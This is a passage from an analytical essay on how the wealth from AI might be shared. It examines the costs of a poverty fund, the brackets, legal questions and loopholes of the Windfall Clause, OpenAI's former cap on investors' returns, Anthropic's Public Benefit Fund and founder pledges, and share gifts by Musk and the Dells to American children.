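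On the needs reading, whether there is a surplus therefore depends on what counts as a basic need. There is some reason to use the $3.00 line, since *Extreme Poverty* (Mahler 2026) associates living on less with not meeting basic needs such as food and shelter. But the line is probably too low, because a healthy diet costs much more, according to Our World in Data. It is also the same for everyone, so someone like Lena would count as having enough.

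Meeting a more generous standard would take several times the money in the pool. The World Bank counts 3.7 billion people below $8.30 a day, a line based on the national poverty lines of upper-middle-income countries. If they fell short by an average of 50 cents a day in ordinary dollars, closing the gap would cost $675 billion a year, even with perfect targeting.

The 1% target also fits poorly with the needs reading, because it would leave 82 million people, 1% of humanity, with unmet claims. Reaching them all would mean paying almost everyone in the countries where they live, so a strict needs rule would be much like an equal payment.

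#### Where the rest of the money goes

In the 23 countries, only $31 billion of the $170 billion closes shortfalls. The other $139 billion either lifts poor people past the line or goes to people who were never below it. On the needs reading, nobody has a claim to this money, and the fund spends it only because it can't identify who needs how much. The spending is much easier to justify on the priority reading, because the line has no special importance and most of the recipients are presumably still poor by world standards. A prioritarian would therefore consider imperfect targeting less wasteful than the 5.5-to-1 ratio of spending to shortfalls suggests.

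Sahoo and colleagues also tested whether a fund could save money by concentrating on people just below the poverty line. With perfect information, this would be the cheapest way to reduce the number of poor people, though it would leave the poorest until last. In practice, it cost at least as much as payments designed to close the shortfall, which favour poorer households, because finding people just below the line requires more precise income predictions than the surveys allow. A fund could therefore help the poorest first without leaving more people in poverty on the same budget.

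Running such a scheme would be fairly cheap. Governments have typically paid $1 to $3 to register each household, plus delivery fees of up to about 3% of the money distributed. Registering a billion households at $3 each would cost $3 billion, and fees of 3% on $350 billion would come to $10.5 billion a year.

The effect on local economies is harder to predict. Payments on this scale would equal 11% of national output in the average country of the 23, compared with the 5% it received in aid in 2023. That much foreign money could push up the local currency, so each dollar would buy less. But one study of cash payments in rural Kenya found that village economies grew by $2.50 for every $1 that came in. The $318 billion estimate leaves out both effects.

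### A smaller pool

Anthropic has proposed putting 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge Contrasts With Elon Musk's SpaceX Stock Price* (2026) valued that stake at $75 billion to $100 billion, based on estimates from before the company went public. At the offering price in November, 5% of the existing shares was worth closer to $55 billion, so even the lower figure may be too high.

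If the fund could sell the whole stake for $75–100 billion, dividing the money equally among everyone in the world would give each person a one-time payment of $9 to $12. Dividing it only among US residents would give each $219 to $292. Selling that many shares at once would probably lower their price and so reduce these amounts.

A 5% yearly payout would be $3.75 billion to $5 billion, or between 46 and 61 cents for each person on Earth. The fund would have to sell shares each year to pay this, and it would shrink unless the share price rose by a little over 5% a year. A family of four would receive about $2 a year, so the first payment might only cover the cost of registering them. With a fund this small, the case for equal cash payments is very weak, even for someone who thinks everyone owns an equal share. It would make more sense to spend the money on something people can use together,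 such as vaccine research.

The sum looks more useful if it goes only to the poorest. The yearly payout would equal a fifth to a quarter of the $19.1 billion in aid grants that donor countries gave for poverty reduction in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division. But it would cover under 2% of the global programme's yearly cost of $318 billion, and spending the whole stake at once would pay for only about three or four months. On the needs reading, the fund would have no surplus and would have to decide whose needs to leave unmet.

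### How much each choice matters

The table below combines the three choices. The rows for the poorest tenth are a simple stand-in for both priority and need. Either rule would give some people in that tenth more than the average shown and others less. The world's poorest tenth here means the 811 million people living on less than $3.00 a day.

| Average payment per recipient | $350 billion a year | $75–100 billion once | $3.75–5 billion a year |
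|---|---|---|---|
| All US residents | $1,022 | $219–292 | $11–15 |
| Poorest tenth of US residents | $10,215 | $2,189–2,919 | $109–146 |
| Everyone on Earth | $43 | $9–12 | $0.46–0.61 |
| Poorest tenth of the world | $432 | $92–123 | $5–6 |

The size of the pool affects the payments most. The Sanders fund's yearly payout would make every payment 70 to 93 times as large as the Anthropic stake's would. Limiting the recipients to US residents makes an equal share 24 times as large. Giving all the money to the poorest tenth makes their payments about 10 times as large and leaves everyone else with nothing.

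This ranking depends partly on the examples, which compare half the stock of the largest American AI companies with a twentieth of one company. A company could also make its pool look much larger by announcing the value of a stake instead of its yearly payout. At a 5% payout rate, the stake's value is 20 times the amount paid out each year.

For most of humanity, however, who is eligible matters more than how the money is divided. A farmer in Niger gets nothing from a fund for Americans, whether it holds $100 billion or $7 trillion and whether the money is divided by equal shares, priority or need. If she is among the world's poorest tenth, she would be better off with an average payment of $5 from the small worldwide pool.

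Enlarging the pool to make up for a larger number of recipients would also be very hard. Paying everyone on Earth $1,022 a year would take $8.4 trillion a year, or nearly 8% of the world's output in 2023. That is almost 80 times the combined annual revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at their rate in the third quarter of 2026. A fund that paid out 5% a year would need $168 trillion in assets, more than one and a half times the world's yearly output. Matching what the American dividend can buy would take less, since $409 would be enough where prices are 40% of American ones.

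## The Windfall Clause

None of the pools that exist today could pay everyone on Earth a substantial income, and a company that became rich enough to do so would have strong reasons to keep the money. The Windfall Clause is a proposal that AI developers sign binding contracts to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. They would sign while that still seemed unlikely, so the promise would have a low expected cost.

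The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A firm could pay its shareholders as usual up to a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, and promise to share any profit above that among all of humanity, either evenly or by some other universal moral standard. Bostrom thought the promise would cost almost nothing, because any particular firm was very unlikely to reach the limit.

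O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked out the suggestion in detail in *The Windfall Clause*. They wrote it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, though OpenAI helped fund the work and employed O'Keefe by the time it appeared. They say they aren't very confident that firms should adopt the Clause, and they offer their numbers as an illustration.

### Why sharing gets cheaper as the pool grows

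Bostrom and two of O'Keefe's co-authors, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, made a moral case for sharing in a separate paper, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI far more capable than people could make the world many times richer.
2. Much of what people want for themselves and others, such as a secure income for everyone, takes only a limited amount of resources.
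3. In a rich enough world, a tiny fraction of all resources would provide it.
4. Giving up that fraction would cost the owners of the rest very little.

World output in 2023 was $107 trillion, or about $13,000 per person. Paying everyone $13,000 a year would take all of the world's output today, but only 1% of it if AI multiplied output by 100.

This is a good argument for a generous minimum, since even someone who thinks people owe little to foreigners could hardly object to giving up so little. But it doesn't settle who should have the other 99%. It also depends on the owners caring about how much they have in absolute terms. Two companies or governments competing for power may care more about their relative positions, and each might refuse to give up 1% unless the other did too.

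The three also argue that everyone alive during the transition to such AI should get some share of the gains, because everyone bears the risk that it goes badly. This extends the case for compensation from people AI has harmed to people it endangers. If the danger is about the same for everyone, the argument supports roughly equal shares.

### The brackets

O'Keefe and colleagues measure a firm's yearly profit before tax as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They treat about 1% as the point where a windfall begins. Because the threshold rises with the world economy, ordinary growth and inflation don't turn an ordinary profit into a windfall.

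The payment works like an income tax, with each rate applying only to the slice of profit inside its bracket. For a firm with a profit of 2% of world output, at the 2023 level of output, the calculation is:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in the slice | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $107 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $963 billion | $9.6 billion |
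| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1,070 billion | $214 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |
| Total | | $2,140 billion | $223.6 billion |

The firm pays 0.209% of world output, a little over 10% of its profit, and keeps more than $1.9 trillion. World output has grown since 2023, so a newer figure would raise all the dollar amounts in the same proportion.

For any profit p between 1% and 10% of world output, the payment as a percentage of world output is

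0.009 + 0.2 × (p − 1).

A firm at exactly 1% therefore gives away only 0.9% of its profit, and a firm at 10% gives away 18%. The 50% rate is largely symbolic, because a firm with a 20% profit margin would have to collect half of all the revenue in the world to reach it.

The small payments below 1% let the firm and the recipients practise while little is at stake. A firm that has already paid for several years would also find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The brackets prevent sudden jumps in the total owed, so a firm always keeps more by earning more.

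### How cheap the promise is

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter conference paper, estimates what signing would cost. Its example is a firm with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when world output might be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. If the firm did earn that much, it would owe $488 billion a year under the brackets. Discounting future payments by 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost today of $649 million. The most generous corporate donor of 2015, the drug company Gilead Sciences, gave $447 million in that year alone.

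The estimate contains a small mistake. Discounting at 10% means dividing by 1.1 for each year of waiting, but the formula multiplies by 0.9, which discounts more heavily. The usual method gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a commitment with no end date, so the conclusion holds.

But it holds only while a windfall is distant and improbable. If investors came to believe that a firm had a 10% chance of the same profits starting in ten years, the expected cost would be about $207 billion, nearly 200 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called their project time-sensitive. Since then, investors have valued Anthropic at over a trillion dollars while it was still losing money, so they presumably see a real chance of very large profits. The clause may therefore no longer be cheap for the leading developers.

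### Why a firm might sign

A firm that signed would benefit at once and pay later, if ever. O'Keefe and colleagues expect it to gain goodwill among customers and an advantage in recruiting. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and many care what their employers do. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one, though such firms may differ in other ways.

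The larger benefit may be political. If one company were taking in a noticeable part of the world's output while many people had lost their jobs, governments would be tempted to tax it heavily or seize it. A company that already owed part of its profit to the public might lose less. A loose precedent comes from the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the size of the profits.

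These reasons conflict with the claim that the promise is cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues describe signing as a "convincing, costly signal" of good intentions, but an expected cost of a few hundred million dollars isn't very costly for a large technology company. They also argue that a firm's willingness to sign is evidence that it doesn't have a good chance of a windfall, since its directors would otherwise be giving away too much. If so, the Clause would tend to attract the firms least likely to owe anything under it.

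*The Windfall Clause* offers a partial answer. Nobody knew in 2020 which developers would succeed, and a firm that thinks its chances are poor may be wrong. The paper also points out that the public could benefit far more than shareholders lose, because shareholders discount a payment forty years away to almost nothing, while the people alive then would get the full amount.

### Whether directors may promise the money

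O'Keefe and colleagues argue that Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, allows the Clause, even though directors of an ordinary American company have to act in its interests, which seems to rule out giving away hundreds of billions of dollars.

Delaware companies may give to charity, and courts rarely second-guess a gift that directors could reasonably expect to help the business. The gift must be reasonable in size, and courts use the tax code as a guide, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the leading case, the judges approved a company's gift of a museum for its chief executive's own art collection, although by one estimate the gift was at least 15% of the company's net income.

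Courts judge a business decision by what the directors knew when they made it, and the Clause's expected cost would be low at signing. The payment could still look excessive in hindsight, since a firm whose profit equaled 2% of world output would owe slightly more than 10% of that profit. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the Clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but they were worth little in 2005.

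Shareholders would normally have three years from the signing to sue. Even if they won later, a court would be reluctant to cancel payments already owed to people who had done nothing wrong.

This argument is careful, but no court has ruled on anything quite like the Clause, and its central step depends on companies signing early. Directors who signed today believing there was a 10% chance of a windfall couldn't rely on the low expected cost. They may have another defence if their company is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are, because directors of these corporations have more freedom to weigh a public purpose against profit.

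### How a signatory could escape

A firm with trillions of dollars at stake would look hard for a way out of the clause, and the simplest is to book the profits in a subsidiary that never signed it. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the worldwide profits of everything it owns. Paying the money out as dividends first wouldn't work either, because a company has to allow for its debts before it pays shareholders.

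Suppose a company bound by the Clause has an AI system that will earn $1 trillion, and would owe $200 billion of that under the Clause. If it sells the system to a company outside the Clause, it will owe part of the sale price too, because the price counts as profit. The seller's shareholders therefore gain nothing from the sale unless the buyer pays more than the system is worth to the seller.

That reply assumes that everyone knows what the system is worth. Greenman, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks what courts would do about a subtler breach, before anyone has suffered obvious damage. He imagines a shareholder who believes, as few others do, that one business unit has a 30% chance of soon developing a product that would trigger the Clause. If the firm sold the unit to that shareholder for $50 billion, the price would fall below the first threshold and the Clause might yield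 nothing. Years later, the recipients would have to prove that the price had been too low. A well-drafted clause could bind whoever buys the firm's AI business, though this would make the business harder to sell.

A developer can also easily reduce its profit without hiding anything, by spending its revenue on computing power and staff, as the leading developers now do. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on the firm's stock-market value instead, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. But a firm might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

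The hardest problem is enforcement. By definition, a firm that owed a windfall payment would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, and it could hire better lawyers than the recipients or bribe officials. The suggested remedies include choosing a country with strong courts, giving the recipients an ownership stake, and giving them access to any AI that the firm uses in a lawsuit. These would help against a firm that mostly obeys the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues admit that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

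### Rivals who don't sign

If two developers are equally promising and only one has signed the Clause, investors should prefer the one that hasn't, because they would keep all of its profits. The Clause could therefore help less generous firms win.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the recipients shares instead of cash. A signatory that needed money could then issue new shares with a prior claim on any windfall, so new investors would lose nothing to the Clause. This would keep the signatory competitive, but each such issue would put more people ahead of the recipients, and a firm that raised enough money this way could leave them with very little. O'Keefe and colleagues write that the Clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not be made safe for signatories.

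A tax would avoid this problem within a country by covering every firm. The Clause's proponents don't claim that it is better than taxation, and the 2019 paper suggests releasing firms from the Clause if the combined burden of the Clause and taxes becomes too high. The Clause's main advantages are that it needs only the consent of individual firms and that it can send money abroad, whereas governments spend tax revenue mostly on their own citizens.

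### Today's profits against the brackets

At the 2023 level of world output, payments begin at a profit of $107 billion, and the 20% rate begins at $1.07 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026, so neither would owe anything if those losses continued. Even if all their revenue were profit, their combined total for a year would only just reach the $107 billion threshold.

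Some large, established companies have made enough profit to owe money under the clause. The oil company Saudi Aramco made about $111 billion in 2018, or 0.129% of that year's world output, and would have owed roughly $250 million. (O'Keefe and colleagues write in one place that no firm is profitable enough to owe anything, but elsewhere they correctly put Aramco in the second bracket.) Google's parent, Alphabet, reported about $120 billion of profit before tax for 2024. Based on 2023 world output, it would have owed 1% of the $13 billion above the threshold, or about $130 million. Most of its profit came from advertising, but the brackets apply to profit from any source.

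At least one firm has therefore come near the first threshold, but none has come near the windfall level, which would take about nine times Alphabet's 2024 profit.

The thresholds also apply to each firm separately, so the total owed depends on how profits are divided among firms. If one company earned 9% of world output, it would owe $1.7 trillion. If ten companies earned 0.9% each, they would owe a total of $86 billion on the same combined profit, about a twentieth as much. The Clause is designed for one or two giant companies and would do little if there were ten very large AI companies, even though most people would still own no part of them.

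*Democratising AI* (2023) presents the Clause as a middle way of sharing AI profits, given the worry that taxes won't be enough if a few laboratories make monopoly profits. But it also says that sharing profits should compensate people for the work behind AI's training data. A clause that pays nothing until profits reach $107 billion is a poor way to do that, because a novelist whose books helped to train a model would get nothing until profits reached that level, which may never happen.

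### Who would receive the money

The Clause specifies what a firm owes much more precisely than who gets it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether every country should receive the same amount, whether shares should be proportional to population, and whether poorer countries should get more, or get it sooner, but they leave these questions for later.

"The Windfall Clause" lists four criteria for a good system of distribution: it should be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the firms. Accountability means guarding against corruption and favouritism, which is required whether benefits are distributed in equal shares, by priority to the worse off or by need. Legitimacy means that everyone should have some say, which doesn't determine how much each person receives. Making the system acceptable to firms is a reason to publicise their generosity, but it gives no reason to pay any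 particular person.

Only effectiveness bears directly on how much each person would receive, and O'Keefe and colleagues define it in two ways. The broad definition is doing the most good per dollar. In practice this would send most of the money to poor people, though without the extra weight that the priority reading gives them. The narrow definition is reducing the harm that AI causes, such as unemployment. That would favour an American accountant who had lost his job to AI over a much poorer farmer in Niger who had never had a job that AI could take.

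An appendix sketches three possible recipients, and these differ more clearly:

| Recipient | How it would use the money | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund | Experts choose projects that raise human welfare most per dollar | None exactly; often similar to priority |
| Windfall Trust | Everyone alive, or every adult, is an equal beneficiary | Equal shares |
| AI for Good Fund | Teams use AI to pursue the United Nations' development goals, such as ending hunger | Need |

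The $223.6 billion from the earlier calculation would pay everyone in the world about $27 a year if divided equally, or $276 each if divided among only the 811 million people in extreme poverty. It would cover about 70% of the estimated $318 billion yearly cost of reducing extreme poverty, measured at the older poverty line, to 1% of the world's population.

O'Keefe and colleagues seem to lean away from equal cash payments. They say a basic income shouldn't be the whole plan, partly because charity evaluators have found that malaria prevention does more good per dollar than cash. But they worry that people in rich countries would object to getting nothing, so they suggest that the expert-run fund could set aside an amount for every country, possibly in proportion to population. This concession to equal shares is meant to win political support rather than to give people something they are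 owed.

So a firm that signed the Clause and paid in full and on time could satisfy whichever reading the recipient adopted. Bostrom's original wording left almost the same choice open.

### The Windfall Trust

A real organisation now has the same name as one of the sketches. Future of Life Institute's *The Windfall Trust* gives the organisation's aim as building a global social safety net against joblessness caused by AI. A safety net usually helps people who have fallen below some standard, which suggests the needs reading.

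Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the summary of a recording with Anna Yelizarova, instead describes a trust whose assets would belong to all of humanity but which would pay a basic income to the poorest first, creating "a steadily rising income floor". Ownership would be equal, but payments would follow the priority reading. Equal ownership is compatible with this order of payment if the money eventually reaches everyone. If it runs out while the floor is still low, most owners will never receive anything from what they own, and someone who thinks people have a right to equal shares could fairly object.

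The organisation has no windfall to distribute, and its job is much broader than managing the proceeds of a clause. In its newsletter, *Windfall Trust*, Cheng describes it as a nonprofit "dedicated to guiding society through the AI economic transition" that publishes articles by experts on AI and the economy.

Work on the contract itself has been slower. *England & Wales & Windfalls* is part of a series meant to test whether courts in seven common-law jurisdictions would uphold the Clause, but its author shelved the project in 2023.

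No AI developer appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI came closest with its former cap on investors' returns, which it adopted in 2019, before O'Keefe and colleagues published their full proposal.

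## Shares set aside by AI companies and their founders

In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under its nonprofit so that it could raise billions of dollars, and it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could collect up to $1 billion, and anything their stake earned beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors, who would be taking less risk. The cap worked like a Windfall Clause with a top rate of 100%, except that it depended on each investor's return rather than on the size of the company's profit.

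OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, instead received ordinary shares in the for-profit company. Its stake was about 26%, worth about $130 billion at the time.

To compare the two arrangements, suppose investors had put in $10 billion and all had the 100-fold limit, so that together they could collect up to $1 trillion:

| Total returns | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
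|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the two arrangements pay the nonprofit the same amount at about $1.35 trillion. With lower limits for later investors, the cap would have started paying sooner. The stake is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI becomes merely a very large company, but far worse if it earns the kind of money that made people worry about sharing AI's benefits.

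Altman argued in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. Competition does make enormous returns less likely. But some investors had made part of their funding conditional on a restructuring, so they presumably saw some chance of reaching the cap, since a cap they were sure never to reach would have cost them nothing.

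The new arrangement keeps a small part of the old one, in that the Foundation will receive additional shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Sales of new shares reduce the Foundation's percentage, but even a 20% stake would be worth $250 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation of OpenAI's current funding round.

The cap and the stake don't determine who gets the nonprofit's money. At the restructuring, the Foundation committed $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to protection against the risks of AI. Its first sizeable grants, in December 2025, totaled about $40 million and went to just over 200 American nonprofits. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which would be at least 0.4% of a $250 billion stake.

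Of these causes, curing diseases comes closest to the needs reading, because people who are ill need treatment. How well it fits depends on which diseases the Foundation chooses and whether people in poor countries can afford the cures. Protection against AI's risks benefits everyone it covers, but it isn't divided into shares that could be larger or smaller.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

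Anthropic announced its own fund on October 18, 2026, eight days before it filed to sell shares to the public. The fund would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline.

The stockholders presumably approved. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports from the S-1 that Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on November 23, or $70 billion at the offering price. The contribution exceeds 5% of the existing shares, which would have been worth $55 billion, because Anthropic also counted shares it may still have to issue.

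The 2% steps could matter more than the original 5%, but their effect depends on how Anthropic calculates them. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the offering price of $83 a share, which would put the first step near $124.50. The second could come at $166, if each step requires a rise of half the original value, or at about $187, if each requires a rise of half the value at the previous step. If the company became ten times as valuable and the board took every step, the Fund would have received 41% of the shares by the first method and 15% by the second. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* points out that the company hasn't said how it will calculate the milestones or whether there is a ceiling. It also points out that the extra steps are discretionary, so the board could decline them all.

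Like the Windfall Clause, the Fund is designed to take a larger part of the company as the company grows. But a signatory to the Clause would owe the money, whereas Anthropic's board is only permitted to give it.

#### Who might receive it

Anthropic writes that the Fund might explore "large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct distributions to specific populations". Its one example is workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. It has already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem and thinks "bolder approaches may be needed".

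If "specific populations" means people who lose work to AI, the payments would be compensation, and their size should depend on what each person lost. If it means people in extreme poverty, the payments would be based on need or on priority to the worse off. The phrase could also cover the residents of a town with a new data centre. It seems to rule out only equal shares for all of humanity, since a specific population excludes some people.

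The size of each payment would depend on who receives the money. A yearly payout of 5% would come to about $3,700 each if split among a million laid-off workers, but less than $5 each if split among everyone in extreme poverty.

#### The case for flexibility

Anthropic made the Fund a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. It says it wanted to be able to move between forms of giving, which would be harder with a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the American tax code. A registered charity must show that its payments serve charitable purposes, and it might struggle to justify cheques to people such as laid-off programmers who still have savings.

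It also makes sense to postpone choosing recipients, because nobody knows which jobs AI will eliminate, or where, and a list drawn up in 2026 could be a poor one by 2030. Anthropic already does some in-house work that has both public and commercial value, such as biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. The Fund could pay for things that would never earn a return.

#### Vagueness and control

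An LLC's flexibility has drawbacks. An American private foundation generally has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but an LLC has no such minimum. Anthropic has announced no timetable for distributions, so the Fund could hold its shares for decades. A donor also permanently gives up control of a gift to an independent charity. When the donor owns the LLC, its control is limited only if it writes rules to that effect, and Anthropic has yet to publish the Fund's detailed governance. It has promised to say more in the coming months and to issue a report on its public benefit. The only firm restriction so far is that the Fund's equity may not pay for lobbying or political giving.

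Anthropic's shareholders don't have full control of the company, however. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the authority to elect a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the other directors. A board chosen this way is less likely than an ordinary one to withhold money from the Fund to please investors. But the people the Fund might pay have no vote on who serves as a director or trustee.

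Elon Musk, who competes with Anthropic, replied to the announcement by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*. That would have removed the managers' discretion, but someone would first have had to decide who counted as the public. Divided equally, the Fund's shares would come to about two and a half for each US resident, or a tenth of a share for each person on Earth.

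### What Anthropic's employees and founders have pledged

Anthropic's employees have pledged shares too. About half take part in a programme in which the company adds three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge and one for each share that newer employees pledge. Valuing the stock at $95 a share, TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Some of the money may then stay in donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants to charities, because these have no annual payout requirement either.

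The founders' pledge is the largest commitment and the least secure. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the offering price. But Canelakes reports that Anthropic describes these pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The founders haven't decided on the recipients, the amounts or the dates.

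It would be unfair to call the pledge empty for that reason. People often keep promises that no court would enforce, and breaking such a public one would be embarrassing. Lawyers who draft an S-1 also have good reason to warn investors against relying on a promise. Still, a poor person who hoped to benefit could not point to anything the founders had promised her specifically.

Anthropic's most recent local gift is a $50 million pledge to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a charity called GLIDE and a firefighters' toy programme. A hungry person in San Francisco has as strong a need as anyone, so most of these grants follow the needs reading among the people covered by the pledge. But the Bay Area is one of the richest regions in the world, and the needs reading by itself gives no reason to start there. The money did not come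 from the Public Benefit Fund, and a company may reasonably do something for its neighbours.

### Two gifts to American children

The day after Anthropic announced its Fund, Musk promised one share in SpaceX, his rocket and AI company, to "every kid in America". The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026) noted that he gave no details. In late November he raised the promise to two shares, one from the company and one from himself.

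At least SpaceX's shares are to go into Trump Accounts, which are tax-advantaged investment accounts for American children created under a 2025 law. The government puts $1,000 into the accounts of citizens born from 2025 to 2028, and private donors can add to the accounts of whole groups of children. Michael Dell, the founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan pledged $6.25 billion to the programme in December 2025. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband have also pledged shares.

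| Donor | Eligible children | Amount each | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Musk | Holders of every "currently active" account | Two shares, about $255 | First share due in December 2026, second after mid-June 2027 |
| Michael and Susan Dell | 25 million aged 10 and under, in ZIP codes with a median income below $150,000 | $250 | Reportedly paid |
| Gwynne Shotwell and her husband | Over 2 million, mainly aged 11–17 in ZIP codes with a median family income of $57,000 or less | One share, about $127 | Pledged |

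#### Musk's equal shares

Musk's gift follows the principle of equal shares within the group he chose, since a billionaire's daughter and a child in foster care would each get two SpaceX shares. He defended the method in a post quoted in The Straits Times' *Musk says every child in the US will get two SpaceX shares*, calling shares "stakes in the future economy" that should go directly to the people.

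About 73 million children live in the United States, so the gift would be worth $18.6 billion at the closing price of $127.44, according to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk says he will give two SpaceX shares* (2026). That is a quarter of the value of Anthropic's Fund, and the gift would reach less than 1% of the world's population.

It may not reach every American child either. SpaceX has promised its share to "currently active" accounts without defining the phrase. More's *SpaceX to give one share to every active Trump Account* cites White House figures of nearly 70 million accounts by October, more than 60 million of which the government had opened automatically. Some 3 million children would miss out even if SpaceX counts all of these, and far more could if it counts only accounts that a parent has claimed. In that case, children whose parents are poor at paperwork would be the most likely to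 miss out. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* adds that a child generally needs a valid Social Security number to have an account, which excludes many children who are in the country illegally.

SpaceX also calls the gift a forward-looking commitment subject to risks and uncertainties, according to Outlook India's *'Every Child In America'*. It is unclear whether Musk's own shares will go through the accounts and follow the same rules.

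Shares that do go into the accounts are riskier than cash because their value depends on one company. Under the programme's rules, a child must generally keep donated stock for five years or until the account's growth period ends. SpaceX's price fell from $146 in mid-October to $127 in late November, so each promised share lost almost $19 in value before anyone had received it.

The gift costs the donors relatively little. At SpaceX's October valuation of about $2 trillion, 146 million shares are around 1% of the company. Musk owns 38% of SpaceX, according to Forbes, and his half of the gift would take about 1.4% of his holding. Anthropic's founders have promised 80% of their holdings but have not said what anyone can expect to receive.

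#### The Dells' income limit

The Dells chose to help less well-off children, though not very selectively. If American children are spread evenly by age, about 45 million are 10 or under, so the Dells' 25 million are more than half. The Los Angeles Times' *Billionaire Ray Dalio joins push to fund Trump Accounts* (2025) gives the conditions in the table and reports that the investor Ray Dalio and his wife adopted much the same ones for a $75 million gift to 300,000 children in Connecticut.

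A limit of $150,000 excludes only prosperous areas, and every child in an area below it gets the same $250. This gives the worse off much less priority than levelling up from the poorest would. Shotwell's income limit comes closer to levelling up. Her gift is also meant to cover some children in foster care and some in military families.

Using ZIP codes spares officials from checking each family's income, but it includes rich families in a ZIP code with a median income of $140,000 and excludes poor families in one at $160,000. Poor 11-year-olds get nothing from the Dells wherever they live.

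The Dells' money seems to have arrived. RedState's *Elon Musk Just Announced an Unimaginable Act of Giving. This Is Amazing* (2026), an enthusiastic article on a conservative website, says all of it had reportedly reached the accounts by October 9. Other figures partly support this. International Business Times Australia's *Elon Musk Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account* reports total deposits of over $9 billion in late November, about $1 billion of which came from families and friends. The government had put in $1.3 billion by an earlier count, so the remainder is large enough to include the Dells' $6.25 billion. But More cites a White House total of just over $4.5 billion, which is too small to include the whole gift and is probably an older number.

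Neither gift does much for a child in need today. Children can withdraw the money only from the age of 18, for purposes such as education or a first home. A six-year-old who goes to school hungry would own an investment worth about $500 but couldn't spend it on food. Critics of the programme also argue that it may mostly benefit families who can afford to add their own money, up to $5,000 a year. One deposit of that size would be about ten times the two gifts combined.

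### Discretion gives nobody a claim

Musk and the Dells were as free to choose their recipients as Anthropic is, but they announced who would get how much, which gives intended recipients grounds to complain if they aren't paid. If a seven-year-old in an eligible ZIP code didn't receive her $250, her parents could say the Dells had promised it to her. They might not win in court, but their complaint would be understandable.

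No one can make that complaint about the OpenAI Foundation or the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Suppose one of them pays for kidney treatment for 10,000 people this year and switches to cancer research next year. The kidney patients will have lost treatment they badly needed but had no right to. Delaware law doesn't help them either, because only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how a public benefit corporation's directors balance profit against its purpose.

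A fund run at its managers' discretion can therefore serve need well or badly, but it can't satisfy the equal-share or needs readings, because under both, each person is owed something specific. It could satisfy the priority reading more easily, because Parfit's view is about which outcomes are better. Managers who sent every dollar to the worst-off people they could reach would be doing what that view recommends, even if those people had no right to the money and the managers could stop at any time.

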